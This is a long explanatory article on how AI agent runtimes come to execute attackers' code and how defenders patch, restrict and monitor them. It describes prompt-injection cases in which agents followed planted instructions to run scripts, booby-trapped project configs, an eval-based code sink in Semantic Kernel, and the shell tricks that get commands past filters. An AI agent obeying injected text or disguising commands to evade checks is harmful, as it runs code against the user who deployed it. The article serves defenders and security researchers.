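# Remote code execution in AI agent runtimes: patching, restriction and process monitoring

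## How an agent runtime comes to run an attacker's code

An AI agent is a language model joined to a separate program, the agent runtime, that acts on the model's output. The model only produces text. The runtime sends it prompts, reads the replies and carries out the actions they specify, such as running a command or editing a file. Coding assistants that work from a developer's terminal, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, are agent runtimes. OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant that people install on their own machines and connect to their own accounts, is another. Companies also build their own runtimes with frameworks like LangChain or Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, which are libraries that handle communication between a model and its tools.

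Remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs code of their choice on a machine they do not control, is a much older problem than AI agents. Security teams rank it among the worst things a software flaw can allow, because the attacker's code can do whatever the account it runs under can do, including reading files, copying access keys and connecting to other machines on the network. Administrators have long guarded against it by installing fixed versions of software, limiting what the software can reach, separating it from anything valuable, and recording what it does. These precautions also apply to agents, but the way a runtime works leaves some gaps in them.

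### One cycle of the runtime

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The runtime builds a prompt from the request, the vendor's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the conversation so far. It sends this prompt to the model, which usually runs on the vendor's servers. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given parameters. Here the function might be "run a command", and the parameter would be the command that starts the project's tests. The runtime checks the call against the permissions the user has set, starts a process to carry it out and adds the output to the prompt. It then sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats.

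A model on its own "can only propose shell commands", according to OpenAI's account of its hosted tools, and other software has to run them and return the results. This cycle can repeat many times before the user sees anything. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls.

Each command the runtime runs is a process, meaning a running program. The process that starts another is its parent, and the one it starts is its child. Children can start children of their own, and the record of which process started which is the process tree. Running tests is routine work for a coding agent (Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists it among the ways the agent checks its changes), and the tree might look like this:

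```
terminal
└── shell                     the developer's own command line
    └── agent runtime         stays running for the whole session
        ├── MCP server        helper program, started with the session
        └── shell             opened for one tool call, then closed
            └── test runner
                ├── test worker
                │   └── git   started by one of the tests
                └── test worker
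```

The runtime itself started only two of these processes, the helper program and the short-lived shell. The contents of the project's test files determined everything that ran below the shell, so a developer who lets an agent run the test suite also lets it run any code in those files.

The helper program in the tree uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to external tools and data. An MCP server can be a remote service that the runtime contacts over the web, or an ordinary local program that the runtime starts on the user's machine and exchanges messages with. Adding a local MCP server to an agent's configuration therefore means telling the runtime to run a program, which matters for several of the attacks below.

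An agent's process tree can grow quickly. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, recorded coding agents at the operating-system level for the security company Sysdig. One session went through five cycles in ten seconds, each with its own shell that ran one command and exited. The developer saw a single response, while the operating system registered 64 program starts, about thirteen per cycle, in a tree several levels deep. This one session isn't an average, but it gives an idea of how much ordinary activity could surround an attacker's process.

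### Why agents differ from ordinary software

A shell starting on a web server that never needs a command line is a strong sign of a break-in, but a coding agent starts one every few seconds. A conventional program's code limits what it will do, so a defender can learn its normal behaviour and look for departures. An agent's behaviour depends on its prompt, which changes with every interaction, and it typically runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. Hernández and Lo Prete conclude that an agent is more like a person at a keyboard than like a conventional program.

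The other difference is that the model receives the developer's request, the contents of files, error messages and the text of web pages as a single prompt, in which nothing reliably marks which parts are instructions and which are material to work on. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, and the model follows them. A comment in a source file or a paragraph in the documentation of a library the project uses can be enough. The attacker needs no account on the machine and no connection to it.

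Web developers had a similar problem when their programs pasted visitors' input straight into database commands. They largely solved it by sending the command and the input separately. Language models have no equivalent separation that holds up against a determined attacker.

Researchers differ on where the fault lies. Writing in May 2026 about flaws they had found in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's security researchers argued that the model behaves as designed when it turns language into tool calls, and that the vulnerability is in frameworks and tools that trust the result. Hernández and Lo Prete place the weakness in the architecture of language models themselves. Both can be right, but while a vendor can release a fix for a framework that trusts too much, nobody can currently issue a patch that guarantees a model will never follow a planted instruction.

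Injected text becomes remote code execution, and can damage the machine, only when something turns it into a running process. An attacker can sometimes start a process without involving the model.

### Three routes to code execution

Many runtimes have a control interface (a port, socket or web page) through which a person or another program configures and commands them. If the interface accepts requests without checking who sent them, anyone who can reach it can make the runtime start a program. Restricting the interface to the local machine is only a partial defence, because a web page open in a browser on that machine may be able to send it requests. In the AutoJack attack that Microsoft (2026) demonstrated, the model only had to visit a malicious page in the agent's browser. The page then contacted a local service of AutoGen Studio, a tool for building agents, and the service started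 the program that the page had named.

An attacker can also run code through the model's output. A code sink is a point in a program that executes data as code or as a command, such as a function that evaluates a string as Python or a call that passes a string to the shell. If text that the model controls reaches a code sink, anyone who can inject a prompt can influence what is executed. In a hotel-search agent that Microsoft's researchers built with Semantic Kernel, the framework inserted the city name from the model's tool call into a line of Python and executed it.

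Users would not have expected the sink in the hotel search, but a coding agent's shell tool is a sink by design, so an attacker needs no programming error to exploit it. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes such an attack on Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent. The agent's task led it to a web page that an attacker controlled. The page contained instructions to download and run a script, and the agent followed them, with every component working as its developers had intended.

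An attacker can also plant code where the runtime will start it automatically. *Before the first prompt* (2026) documents two cases from tests by researchers at Datadog, a monitoring company. Both begin when a developer downloads an unfamiliar project, opens it in a coding agent and confirms that they trust the folder. In Codex, a configuration file in the project could name a program to run as a local MCP server, and Codex started it immediately. In Claude Code, the project's settings could change where the runtime looked for Git, the version control program, so a routine startup check ran a substitute supplied by the project. Neither case required a prompt, a reply from the model or the developer's approval of a command.

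OpenAI had already made Codex require a separate review of hooks, which are commands that run at fixed moments in a session, but the MCP server started outside that review. Attackers are also using this kind of opening. Datadog cites three malicious packages on npm, the public registry of JavaScript code, that installed hooks in Claude Code to run the attacker's commands each time a developer reopened the project. OpenClaw has a similar problem with skills, which are add-ons that users download from a public registry. In guidance from February 2026, Microsoft compared installing a skill to installing privileged code and noted reports of malware published as skills in public registries.

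Attackers can combine these routes. Another Semantic Kernel flaw let an injected prompt direct the agent to save a file anywhere on the machine. The model's output supplied the location, which could be the Windows folder whose contents run at the next sign-in.

The best-known classification of such risks comes from OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software security problems. It released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 researchers and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), lists "Unexpected Code Execution" as item ASI05 and ties it to natural-language paths that lead to RCE. Slides by Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work, summarise the item as unsafe code generation, shell execution and unsafe loading of stored objects,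 triggered by crafted prompts or poisoned inputs. That description fits the code sink well, but fits an open control interface or a booby-trapped project file less well. The list puts compromised tools and MCP connections under a separate item on supply chains.

Academic research has paid little attention to this part of the problem. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. They counted 56 on malicious input, including prompt injection, and only 4 on flaws in the layer where the agent acts, such as code injection and escapes from isolation. The figure of 4 looks too low, since a table in the same review cites nine works under that layer, but even nine is few. Hossain and colleagues say researchers have focused on input because they can attack it with access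 to the model alone, without building a full agent. Much of the detailed evidence on code execution has come instead from companies that make agents or sell products to protect them, and some of those companies have an interest in making the problem look large.

### What each kind of defence can do

Patching removes a known flaw. When a vendor or researcher reports one, it normally receives a CVE, a public identifier that lets scanning software check whether a company's machines are running versions known to be vulnerable. Patching worked about as well as it can for the hotel-search flaw, since Microsoft released a corrected version and users only had to upgrade, without rewriting their agents. But the Auto-GPT attack exploited no programming error in the shell tool, so there was nothing in the tool to patch. Datadog's two cases depend on a developer's decision to trust a folder, and a vendor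 could reasonably regard what happens after that as intended behaviour. If no one assigns a CVE, the scanning software will not detect the problem.

Restriction limits what an attacker can reach. An administrator can close the port, remove a tool the agent does not need, or accept only certain values for a parameter. Microsoft's researchers say to treat any tool parameter the model can influence as if the attacker had written it. Restriction's great advantage over patching is that it does not depend on anyone having discovered a particular flaw. However, it can make an agent less useful. A hotel-search agent still works if its search box accepts only city names, but a coding agent that cannot run commands is of little use for coding.

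Isolation limits the damage an attacker's code can do, on the assumption that such code will eventually run. The usual method is a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, network addresses and system functions that a process can reach. A sandbox works much the same way whether the code came through an open port, an injected prompt or a project file. Microsoft recommends running OpenClaw only on a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with dedicated accounts and a plan for rebuilding the system. However, the agent still needs some files and credentials to do its work, and an attacker whose code runs inside the sandbox gets access to those. Isolation can also fail. Auto-GPT was running in a container, a common form of isolation, but configuration errors let the attacker's commands escape.

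Monitoring software outside the agent can record what an attacker's instructions do on the machine, because to do anything there they must eventually start a process, open a file or make a connection. The operating system cannot observe the model being misled, because that happens inside the model's computation, usually on somebody else's servers. Hernández and Lo Prete therefore based their detection rules on what agent processes do and left out the attack technique. Recording an attack does not stop it, and someone still has to tell the attacker's shell from the dozens that the agent opened for good reasons.

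Monitoring can also show whether anyone used the flaw before the fix arrived, which patching cannot. Microsoft advises customers to work out when each machine was vulnerable, from the day the flawed version was installed until the corrected one replaced it, and to search the records from that period for unexpected child processes, outbound connections and programs set to start automatically. If they find any, Microsoft advises treating the whole machine as potentially compromised and replacing every credential the agent could use.

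## Finding and patching vulnerable agent software

A patched version of Semantic Kernel protects only the people who install it. Administrators first have to find every vulnerable copy by comparing the software on each machine with published advisories. They then have to decide which updates are urgent, install them and check that they worked. Administrators have done this for decades with browsers and operating systems, but agent software makes several of these steps harder, starting with finding the vulnerable copies.

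### Taking inventory

Most companies keep a software inventory, a list of the programs and versions on each machine, and build much of it from the records that installers leave with the operating system. Agent frameworks are often installed without leaving these records. For example, a developer can install LangChain with pip, the standard installer for Python packages, which copies the files into a folder that may belong to a single project and doesn't add them to the operating system's list of installed programs. Microsoft warns that standard inventories may miss packages installed this way. One laptop can also hold several copies of a package at different versions, and updating one copy doesn't update the others.

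A scanner can find these copies by searching the disk. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, does this on Windows, although it had to temporarily disable the search after it caused problems on some machines. On Linux, Tenable reports each independent copy of a vulnerable package separately. By default it leaves out copies managed by the distribution, since distributors often fix a flaw without changing the version number.

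Microsoft has updated its cloud scanners to detect vulnerable versions of LangChain's core package in containers and virtual machines. When it announced the change, it was still extending coverage to other platforms. Customers who have connected their code repositories to the service can also search them for the package.

An inventory of packages still leaves out much of what an agent can run. OpenClaw may be on a workstation, in a virtual machine or in a container, according to Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), and each installation can load its own skills. A useful inventory would therefore list the runtime, its skills and its local MCP servers. Records of running processes can help fill the remaining gaps, because even an unlisted runtime has to start a process to do anything.

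### Matching versions to advisories

An advisory normally gives the range of versions that contain a flaw, and the administrator or a scanner checks the inventory against it. One such flaw, CVE-2025-68664, was in the code that LangChain's core package uses to save objects as text and rebuild them later. LangChain labels its own saved objects with a reserved key, but the package did not neutralise that key when it appeared in user data. An attacker could therefore insert the key to make LangChain rebuild objects of their choosing, and could extract secrets such as access keys.

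The developers maintained two series of the package and fixed the flaw in both, with versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. A check that accepted everything newer than 0.3.81 would wrongly pass version 1.2.4. The search query that Microsoft published for its customers checks each series separately.

The published range can also be wrong, as users of Langflow discovered in March 2026.

### The Langflow flaw

Langflow is a popular open-source program for building agents and other AI workflows by connecting blocks on a screen. Users can make a workflow, or "flow", public so that anyone can run it without an account. The part of the server that prepared public flows also accepted a replacement definition from the visitor and executed any Python code in it. An attacker could therefore run code on the server with a single web request.

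Langflow's developers published an advisory for the flaw, CVE-2026-33017, at 20:05 UTC on 17 March. Within hours, researchers at Sysdig put decoy servers running vulnerable versions of Langflow online. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attack on them came at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours after the advisory. Nobody had yet published working attack code. Sysdig concluded that attackers had built their own from the advisory, which named the vulnerable part of the server and explained the mechanism.

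The earliest requests only tested whether the servers were vulnerable. Less than five hours later, an attacker was copying the servers' environment variables, where Langflow installations typically keep database passwords and the keys to cloud and model accounts. Attackers also searched for configuration files and took the secrets in them. Sysdig saw only six source addresses in 48 hours, and thinks that one operator probably controlled four of them and another the remaining two. This small sample is enough to show how soon an attack can come, though attackers may have reached other people's servers even earlier.

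The developers had fixed an earlier flaw elsewhere in Langflow by requiring a login, but they could not fix this one that way because public flows exist so that strangers can run them. Aviral Srivastava, the researcher who reported the new flaw, said in The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* that the server should instead run only the stored version of a public flow and never accept a flow definition from a visitor. Both flaws led to the same code sink, and the earlier fix had closed only one way of reaching it.

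It was then unclear which version contained the fix. The release notes for version 1.8.2 mentioned a fix, and both the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's advisory database listed that version as safe. The project's own advisory gave 1.9.0, which the developers had not yet released. In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), researchers at the software company JFrog, report that they could not find the fix in the code of 1.8.2. They then tried a publicly available attack on that version, and it worked on both the Python package and the official container image.

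Langflow's maintainers confirmed that 1.9.0 was the corrected version. Consistent with this, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, now lists versions up to 1.8.4 as affected. Updating to 1.9.0 is no longer enough, since IBM lists later flaws in versions up to 1.10.3.

The last step in patching is to verify the fix, and Engelberg and Ouzan's test did this unusually thoroughly. Most administrators will not attack their own servers, but they can check which version is running. A Python program generally keeps using the code it loaded when it started, so a runtime that is running during an update remains vulnerable until someone restarts it. A container keeps its old packages until someone replaces it with one built from an updated image.

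### How soon attacks begin

Attackers exploit few published vulnerabilities, and they take longer to exploit most of those than they took with Langflow. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), and VulnCheck, a company that tracks such attacks, keeps a longer one. VulnCheck added 495 KEVs to its list in the first half of 2026, equal to about 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period, according to its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

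Attackers had exploited 116 of the 495 (23.43%) on or before the day the CVE was published, down from 28.93% in 2025. The median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80. Both figures could fall because the percentage covers only the earliest attacks, while the median depends on the whole list, including old flaws that attackers have only recently started to exploit. For 148 of the 495, the first known attack came more than a year after publication.

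Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports a mean time to exploitation of minus seven days. This differs from VulnCheck's figure partly because Mandiant counts from the release of a patch and VulnCheck from the publication of a CVE. A few flaws that attackers exploited in secret long before a patch can also make the mean negative, even when most attacks come after the patch. For example, if attackers first used one flaw 225 days before its patch and four others 10, 30, 60 and 90 days after theirs, the mean would be minus seven days, but the median would be 30 days after the patch.

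The companies also count different flaws. Rapid7, another security company, found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to CISA's list fell from 8.5 days to five. CISA's list is much shorter than VulnCheck's. Of 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its own decoy machines, CISA had listed only 12.

Sysdig cites a project called Zero Day Clock, which puts the median time to exploitation at 771 days in 2018 and at hours in 2024. If the project groups flaws by the year they were published, its figures make exploitation in recent years look faster than it is, because recent flaws that will first be exploited years from now are not yet counted. VulnCheck warns of a similar problem with its own figures for recent flaws.

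For someone planning updates, the share of flaws attacked early is probably more useful than any average. Attackers were already exploiting nearly a quarter of the flaws on VulnCheck's list by the time their CVEs were published, and they began exploiting another 75, or about 15%, within 31 days of publication.

AI products account for 28 of the 495 (under 6%), including flaws in Langflow, OpenClaw and the model-running program Ollama, but VulnCheck reports an increase. It also saw attackers use two other Langflow flaws to steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. Neither was on CISA's list, so a company that patched only the flaws listed there would have missed both.

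### Deciding what to patch first

The number of published CVEs grew by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of new known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) grew by only 10%. Administrators therefore have more updates to install, and a smaller share of them fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Many companies have ranked updates by CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10. CVSS does not measure whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether attackers can reach the machine.

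CISA replaced this approach for US federal civilian agencies on 10 June 2026, in a binding order called Binding Operational Directive 26-04. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the urgency of a fix depends on four questions:

- Is the vulnerable machine publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw, as identified by its CVE, on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
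- Does the attack give partial or total control of the machine?

CISA publishes answers to the last three, and each agency has to work out the first for itself. Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, sets out the deadlines for all sixteen combinations, which fit into a smaller table:

| | Automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Not automatable, partial control |
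|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exposed, on CISA's list** | 3 days, with triage | 3 days | 3 days, with triage | 14 days |
| **Exposed, not listed** | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| **Not exposed, on CISA's list** | 3 days, with triage | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| **Not exposed, not listed** | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

"Triage" means the agency must also check the machine for signs that an attacker has already broken in. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. An agency can change its deadline by changing the conditions that set it, for instance by taking a server off the internet. Carpenter (2026) points out in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* that the deadlines are in calendar days, so an advisory published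 on a Friday leaves little time.

From 7 December 2026, agencies must follow the deadlines and should treat them as maximums, according to FedRAMP (2026), the government programme that certifies cloud services for federal use.

The directive would have required agencies to patch exposed Langflow servers sooner. CISA added the Langflow flaw to its list on 25 March, eight days after the advisory, and the rules then in force gave agencies until 8 April to fix it. Under the new table, agencies have three days to fix a flaw on an exposed server if attackers can exploit it automatically to take total control, whether or not CISA has listed it.

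The priority on publicly exposed systems fits a coding agent on a laptop less well. A system is exposed if outsiders can connect to it, but an attacker who plants a prompt or a project file does not need to connect to the laptop. The laptop would normally count as unexposed, so unless CISA had listed the flaw, the agency would have 60 days to fix it or could wait for the next upgrade. Carpenter defends the priority by saying that the vast majority of exploitation happens on exposed systems. That is a sensible basis for ranking servers, but an agent that reads web pages itself brings the attacker's material onto the laptop.

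### How long a machine stays exposed

The Langflow timeline can serve to compare patching schedules. The dangerous period runs from the first attack until the administrator installs the fix:

hours exposed = hours from advisory to installation − hours from advisory to first attack

If the fix is installed before the first attack, the exposure is zero. Suppose attacks begin 20 hours after the advisory and the fix is available with the advisory. A company that installs updates weekly may have just finished a round when the advisory appears. It then installs the fix 168 hours later, after 148 hours of exposure. An agency that uses all of a three-day deadline installs the fix after 72 hours and is exposed for 52.

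The weekly figure is the worst case. If advisories are equally likely at any point in the week, the average exposure is about 65 hours, and about 12% of the time the company is not exposed at all. Daily updates would cut the worst case to four hours.

In practice, patching is often much slower than any of these schedules. Sysdig puts the median time to deploy a patch at about 20 days, or 460 hours of exposure on the same assumptions. *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026) cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which gives a median of 43 days, up from 32. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list.

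The calculation also assumes that a fix is available to install. On 26 March, more than a week after the first attacks, Langflow still had no finished release with a working fix. Users waiting for one had been exposed for at least 175 hours, however quickly they could install it. Engelberg and Ouzan recommended switching to a development build, which had withstood their test. Sysdig advised anyone without a patched version to block access to the vulnerable part of the server or turn off public flows.

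### Fixes that nobody announced

OpenCode is a widely used open-source coding agent. When a user connected it to a remote MCP server that required a login, OpenCode opened a sign-in page at a web address supplied by the server. On Windows, a library it used passed that address to PowerShell, a command-line shell, without quoting it properly. PowerShell could then treat part of the address as a command, so a malicious server could run code on the user's machine. Researchers at Pillar Security reported the flaw privately at the end of August 2026.

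According to *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026), Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, replied about a month later that malicious MCP servers are "outside their threat model". It fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33 on 28 September, but published no advisory and requested no CVE. Versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 are vulnerable. Anomaly added a check on the type of address, but Pillar's researchers say this could not stop the attack by itself, because an ordinary secure web address can carry the command. They consider the crucial change to be an update to the library, which now quotes the address correctly.

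Anomaly's position has some merit, since users choose their MCP servers and anyone who installs a local one has agreed to run a program. But this flaw involved remote servers, which people do not normally expect to run commands on their computers. A maintainer who considers such an attack the user's responsibility could still announce the fix.

Because the flaw has no CVE, ordinary scanners miss it and CISA's table has no place for it. But Microsoft's security testers point out in Microsoft Tech Community's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* that a patch also discloses the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. For three weeks, until Pillar published its account on 19 October, attackers could study the OpenCode fix while most users had no reason to hurry to update. The practical answer is to keep agent software on its newest version, whether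 or not there is an advisory.

### Fixes that did not last

The newest version of an agent is not always the safest. In September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws in seven coding agents, under the name GitSpawn. All of them involved Git, which has a performance setting that names a helper program for detecting changed files. Git reads this setting from a configuration file inside the project. Coding agents run Git in the background to check for changed files, so a malicious project could name its own program in the setting and Git would start it.

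The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that the program ran outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In some agents it ran before the user had accepted the prompt to trust the folder. The attack requires the victim to receive the project as a complete folder, for example in an archive or on a shared drive, because Git's usual clone command does not copy the dangerous configuration.

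Version 2.0.34 of Claude Code, released in November 2025, had already fixed this problem by not running the Git command until the user accepted the trust prompt. Manifold found the earlier behaviour again in version 2.1.193, released in June 2026. A user who installed every update would at some point have moved from a version with the fix to one without it. A scanner that treated every version from 2.0.34 onwards as safe would not have flagged version 2.1.193 as vulnerable.

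Manifold retested several of the agents on 1 September, when the position was as follows:

| Agent | Versions affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| goose | All before 1.44.0 | 1.44.0 |
| Codex CLI | 0.102.0 to 0.130.0 | 0.131.0 |
| Claude Code, startup | Confirmed in 2.1.193 | 2.1.196 or earlier |
| Claude Code, a separate review command | Confirmed in 2.1.252 | No fix yet |
| Hermes Agent | Confirmed in 0.18.2 and 0.21.0 | No fix yet |
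| Qwen Code | Confirmed in 0.19.6 and 0.22.3 | No fix yet |
| Grok Build | Confirmed in 0.2.93 and 1.0.13 | No fix yet |

Cursor, the seventh agent, also had a fix by then. OpenAI published three CVEs for the Codex flaws and credited three other research groups, so several teams had found the same weakness independently.

An agent's developers can close this route by overriding the setting each time the agent calls Git. grith, which sells a security product for coding agents, tried the attack on one version of Git in three configurations. The attack succeeded against Git's default settings and against a 2022 protection often recommended for this problem, but failed when the tester blanked the setting, as Claude Code now does on every Git call. Users of an unpatched agent can inspect the project's Git configuration before opening a folder someone has sent them, as Manifold advises in Expert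 Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*.

### Attacks before any fix

Attackers sometimes find a flaw before defenders do. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attacker, whom Amazon links to China with moderate confidence, using several AI agents to try to gain command-line access to servers at East Asian universities. One server ran MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images with AI, which is not an agent runtime. In September 2026, the agents discovered that its upload feature let them write files outside the intended folder. They went from mapping the application to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes, then took full control of the server.

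The agents failed to get into a database at one university after about 16 hours, and failed on another server after trying more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. But they needed only one unknown flaw to get in, and no patching schedule could have protected the server that had it.

The campaign began on 8 September and lasted about two days. Amazon published its findings on 20 November. CISA added the flaw to its list on 23 November, more than ten weeks after the attackers' agents first used it, and gave federal agencies until 26 November to patch it.

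## Checking what the model passes to tools and the shell

Developers can prevent many flaws that would otherwise need patching by following Microsoft's rule that any tool parameter the model can influence counts as attacker-controlled. The runtime cannot tell whether the model copied a value from the user's request or from a web page, so it has to check every value before using it. Developers can easily overlook this because the values seem to come from the program's own model.

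### From a city name to running code

In the hotel-search agent that Microsoft's researchers built, the path from parameter to code sink is short. A user asks for hotels in Paris, and the model replies with a call to the search function in which the city is "Paris". Semantic Kernel then narrows the list to hotels in that city and ranks the remaining ones by similarity to the request. To narrow the list, it wrote a line of Python:

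```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

This lambda, a small function without a name, takes a hotel record and checks whether its city is Paris. Semantic Kernel built the line as text by putting the model's value between the quotation marks, then passed it to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code.

Python treats the next quotation mark as the end of the city name. The apostrophe in L'Aquila would therefore end the name after one letter and make the line invalid. An attacker could exploit this by supplying a "city" that closes the quotation early and continues with Python code. Microsoft's researchers did this with a single prompt and opened the calculator on the machine running the agent, a common harmless way to prove code execution.

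The flaw, CVE-2026-26030, affected the Python edition of Semantic Kernel before version 1.39.4. An agent was vulnerable only if its search tool used the framework's in-memory store with the default filter and an attacker could get text into the prompt. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), the official record of the flaw, recommends that anyone unable to upgrade avoid using that store in production.

### Why the blocklist failed

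Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen the danger, so the framework checked each filter before running it. It parsed the filter into a syntax tree, which breaks code into parts such as comparisons, names and function calls. It rejected anything that was not a lambda, then searched the tree for blocklisted names, including those of functions that open files or run other code. It then ran the filter with Python's built-in functions removed.

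All three precautions had gaps. The blocklist lacked several names that an attacker could use to reach the operating system. The test for a lambda achieved little, since a lambda can contain a harmful expression. Removing the built-in functions didn't help either, because every Python value links to its type, and code can follow such links to the features the developers had tried to remove. The blocklist check also ignored one notation completely, though the researchers didn't need to use it.

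Adding the missing names would have stopped this particular attack. But Python offers many ways to do the same thing, and the developers would have had to think of all of them. The corrected version instead applies four checks, most of which define what a filter may contain:

- **Syntax:** a filter may use only certain kinds of expression, such as comparisons, and/or logic, arithmetic and fixed values.
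- **Function calls:** it may call only functions on a list of safe ones.
- **Attributes:** it may not use the attributes that lead from a value to its type and onwards.
- **Names:** the only variable it may mention is its own parameter, `x` in the example.

Only the check on attributes is still a blocklist, and an attacker who found a gap in it would be limited to the permitted functions. Mistakes in allowlists tend to come to light sooner than mistakes in blocklists. If a developer leaves a harmless function off an allowlist, someone's search stops working and they complain, whereas a dangerous function missing from a blocklist causes no visible problem until an attacker finds it.

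For a test this simple, the framework could also avoid generating code and compare each hotel's city directly with the requested city. The framework would then treat the model's value only as data.

Other frameworks have had similar problems. Spring AI, a framework for Java programs, translated search filters into database queries without properly escaping the values in them. According to Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026), user input could alter the query, which is less serious than running code but has the same cause. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point disclosed 11 vulnerabilities in six agent frameworks, including LangChain, CrewAI and Google's Agent Development Kit. According to Callahan's *Agent Frameworks Fail Security Boundary Test*, most were familiar types of flaw, such as unsafe loading of stored objects and unchecked file paths, and Google at first declined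 to call the flaw in its framework a bug.

### Filters that read a command differently from the shell

A coding agent's shell tool takes a whole command as its parameter, and tightly restricting which commands it accepts would leave the agent unable to do much. Many runtimes therefore compare the text of each command with a list of dangerous patterns. Even a complete list would not make this safe, because the shell rewrites a command before running it. It removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and can run one command inside another and insert the output. In the harmless command `echo $HOME`, the filter checks the characters `$HOME`, but the program receives the location of the user's home folder. An attacker can use this rewriting to disguise a dangerous command so that it matches a pattern only after the filter has let it through.

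*GuardFall*, a survey that the security company Adversa AI published in June 2026, measured how common the problem is. After finding the weakness in Hermes Agent, the company's researchers examined ten other popular open-source agents. For each agent with a filter, they extracted the code that checked commands and ran it on disguised commands. The disguises used quotation marks, variables, nested commands, encoded text that another program decodes and runs, or ordinary programs with destructive options. Where the defences looked weak, the researchers ran the whole agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, planted instructions in material the agent would read, and checked whether a marker file had changed.

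They concluded that ten of the eleven agents were exploitable, but these ten had very different defences:

| Defence | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns compared with the raw text | Hermes Agent, OpenCode, goose | Almost no protection: 16 of 16 disguised commands passed in OpenCode and 22 of 23 in goose |
| Command split into words before the comparison | Cline (optional setting), Roo Code | 2 of 13 passed in Cline and 4 of 18 in Roo Code |
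| No filter, user approves commands | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once the user turns on automatic approval |
| Commands run in a container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Protected unless the user chooses to run without the container |
| Command analysed much as the shell would | Continue | None of 21 passed without a request for permission |

The researchers defeated a filter in only five of the ten agents. The other five were exploitable because users can switch off the main protection, so "ten of eleven" overstates how often the filters failed. The attacks also required the model to produce the harmful command and the agent to run it without asking for approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused when asked outright, but often complied when the command looked like a routine step in a project's build file or documentation. Adversa AI notes that automated build systems usually run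 commands without asking, and that a malicious project could turn on automatic test runs in Aider through a configuration file. The company tested no closed-source agents and used only one model.

Continue, the agent that withstood testing, splits a command into words and removes the quotation marks, as the shell does. It asks the user about any command that contains a variable or sends output to an interpreter such as Python. It also applies its rules to nested commands and refuses some destructive commands outright. Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could reproduce the design in two days. Continue can still miss a nested command inside quotation marks, and its rules do not cover every destructive option of every program.

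The design also requires approval for many harmless commands, such as creating a folder named after today's date, which normally involves a nested command. Developers who tire of the questions can skip them by using an automatic mode in Continue's command-line version. In the live test, the normal editor version stopped or asked about all 24 attacks. In automatic mode, Continue stopped only the attacks it refused outright, and the other 18 ran or would have run.

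### Permitted programs with dangerous arguments

A runtime can start programs directly, which avoids the shell's rewriting, and permit only those on an allowlist. Allowlists often include programs that search files or show a project's history, because these appear only to read data. But many of these programs have options that write files or start other programs. In argument injection, an attacker supplies such an option to a permitted program.

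Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* describes successful attacks on three popular agents, which the security consultancy could not name while the vendors were still dealing with its reports. One agent ran tests without asking the user, and its test program had an option for running the tests through another program, so the attacker only had to specify the shell. Another agent blocked the best-known options of this kind, but the researchers looked for options the filter had missed and found one permitted program that could write a file and another that could execute it.

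In the remaining case, the agent's developers had given the model a search function instead of a command line. The function passed the search term to a search program. That program treated a term beginning with a hyphen as an option, so the attacker could still change what the program did.

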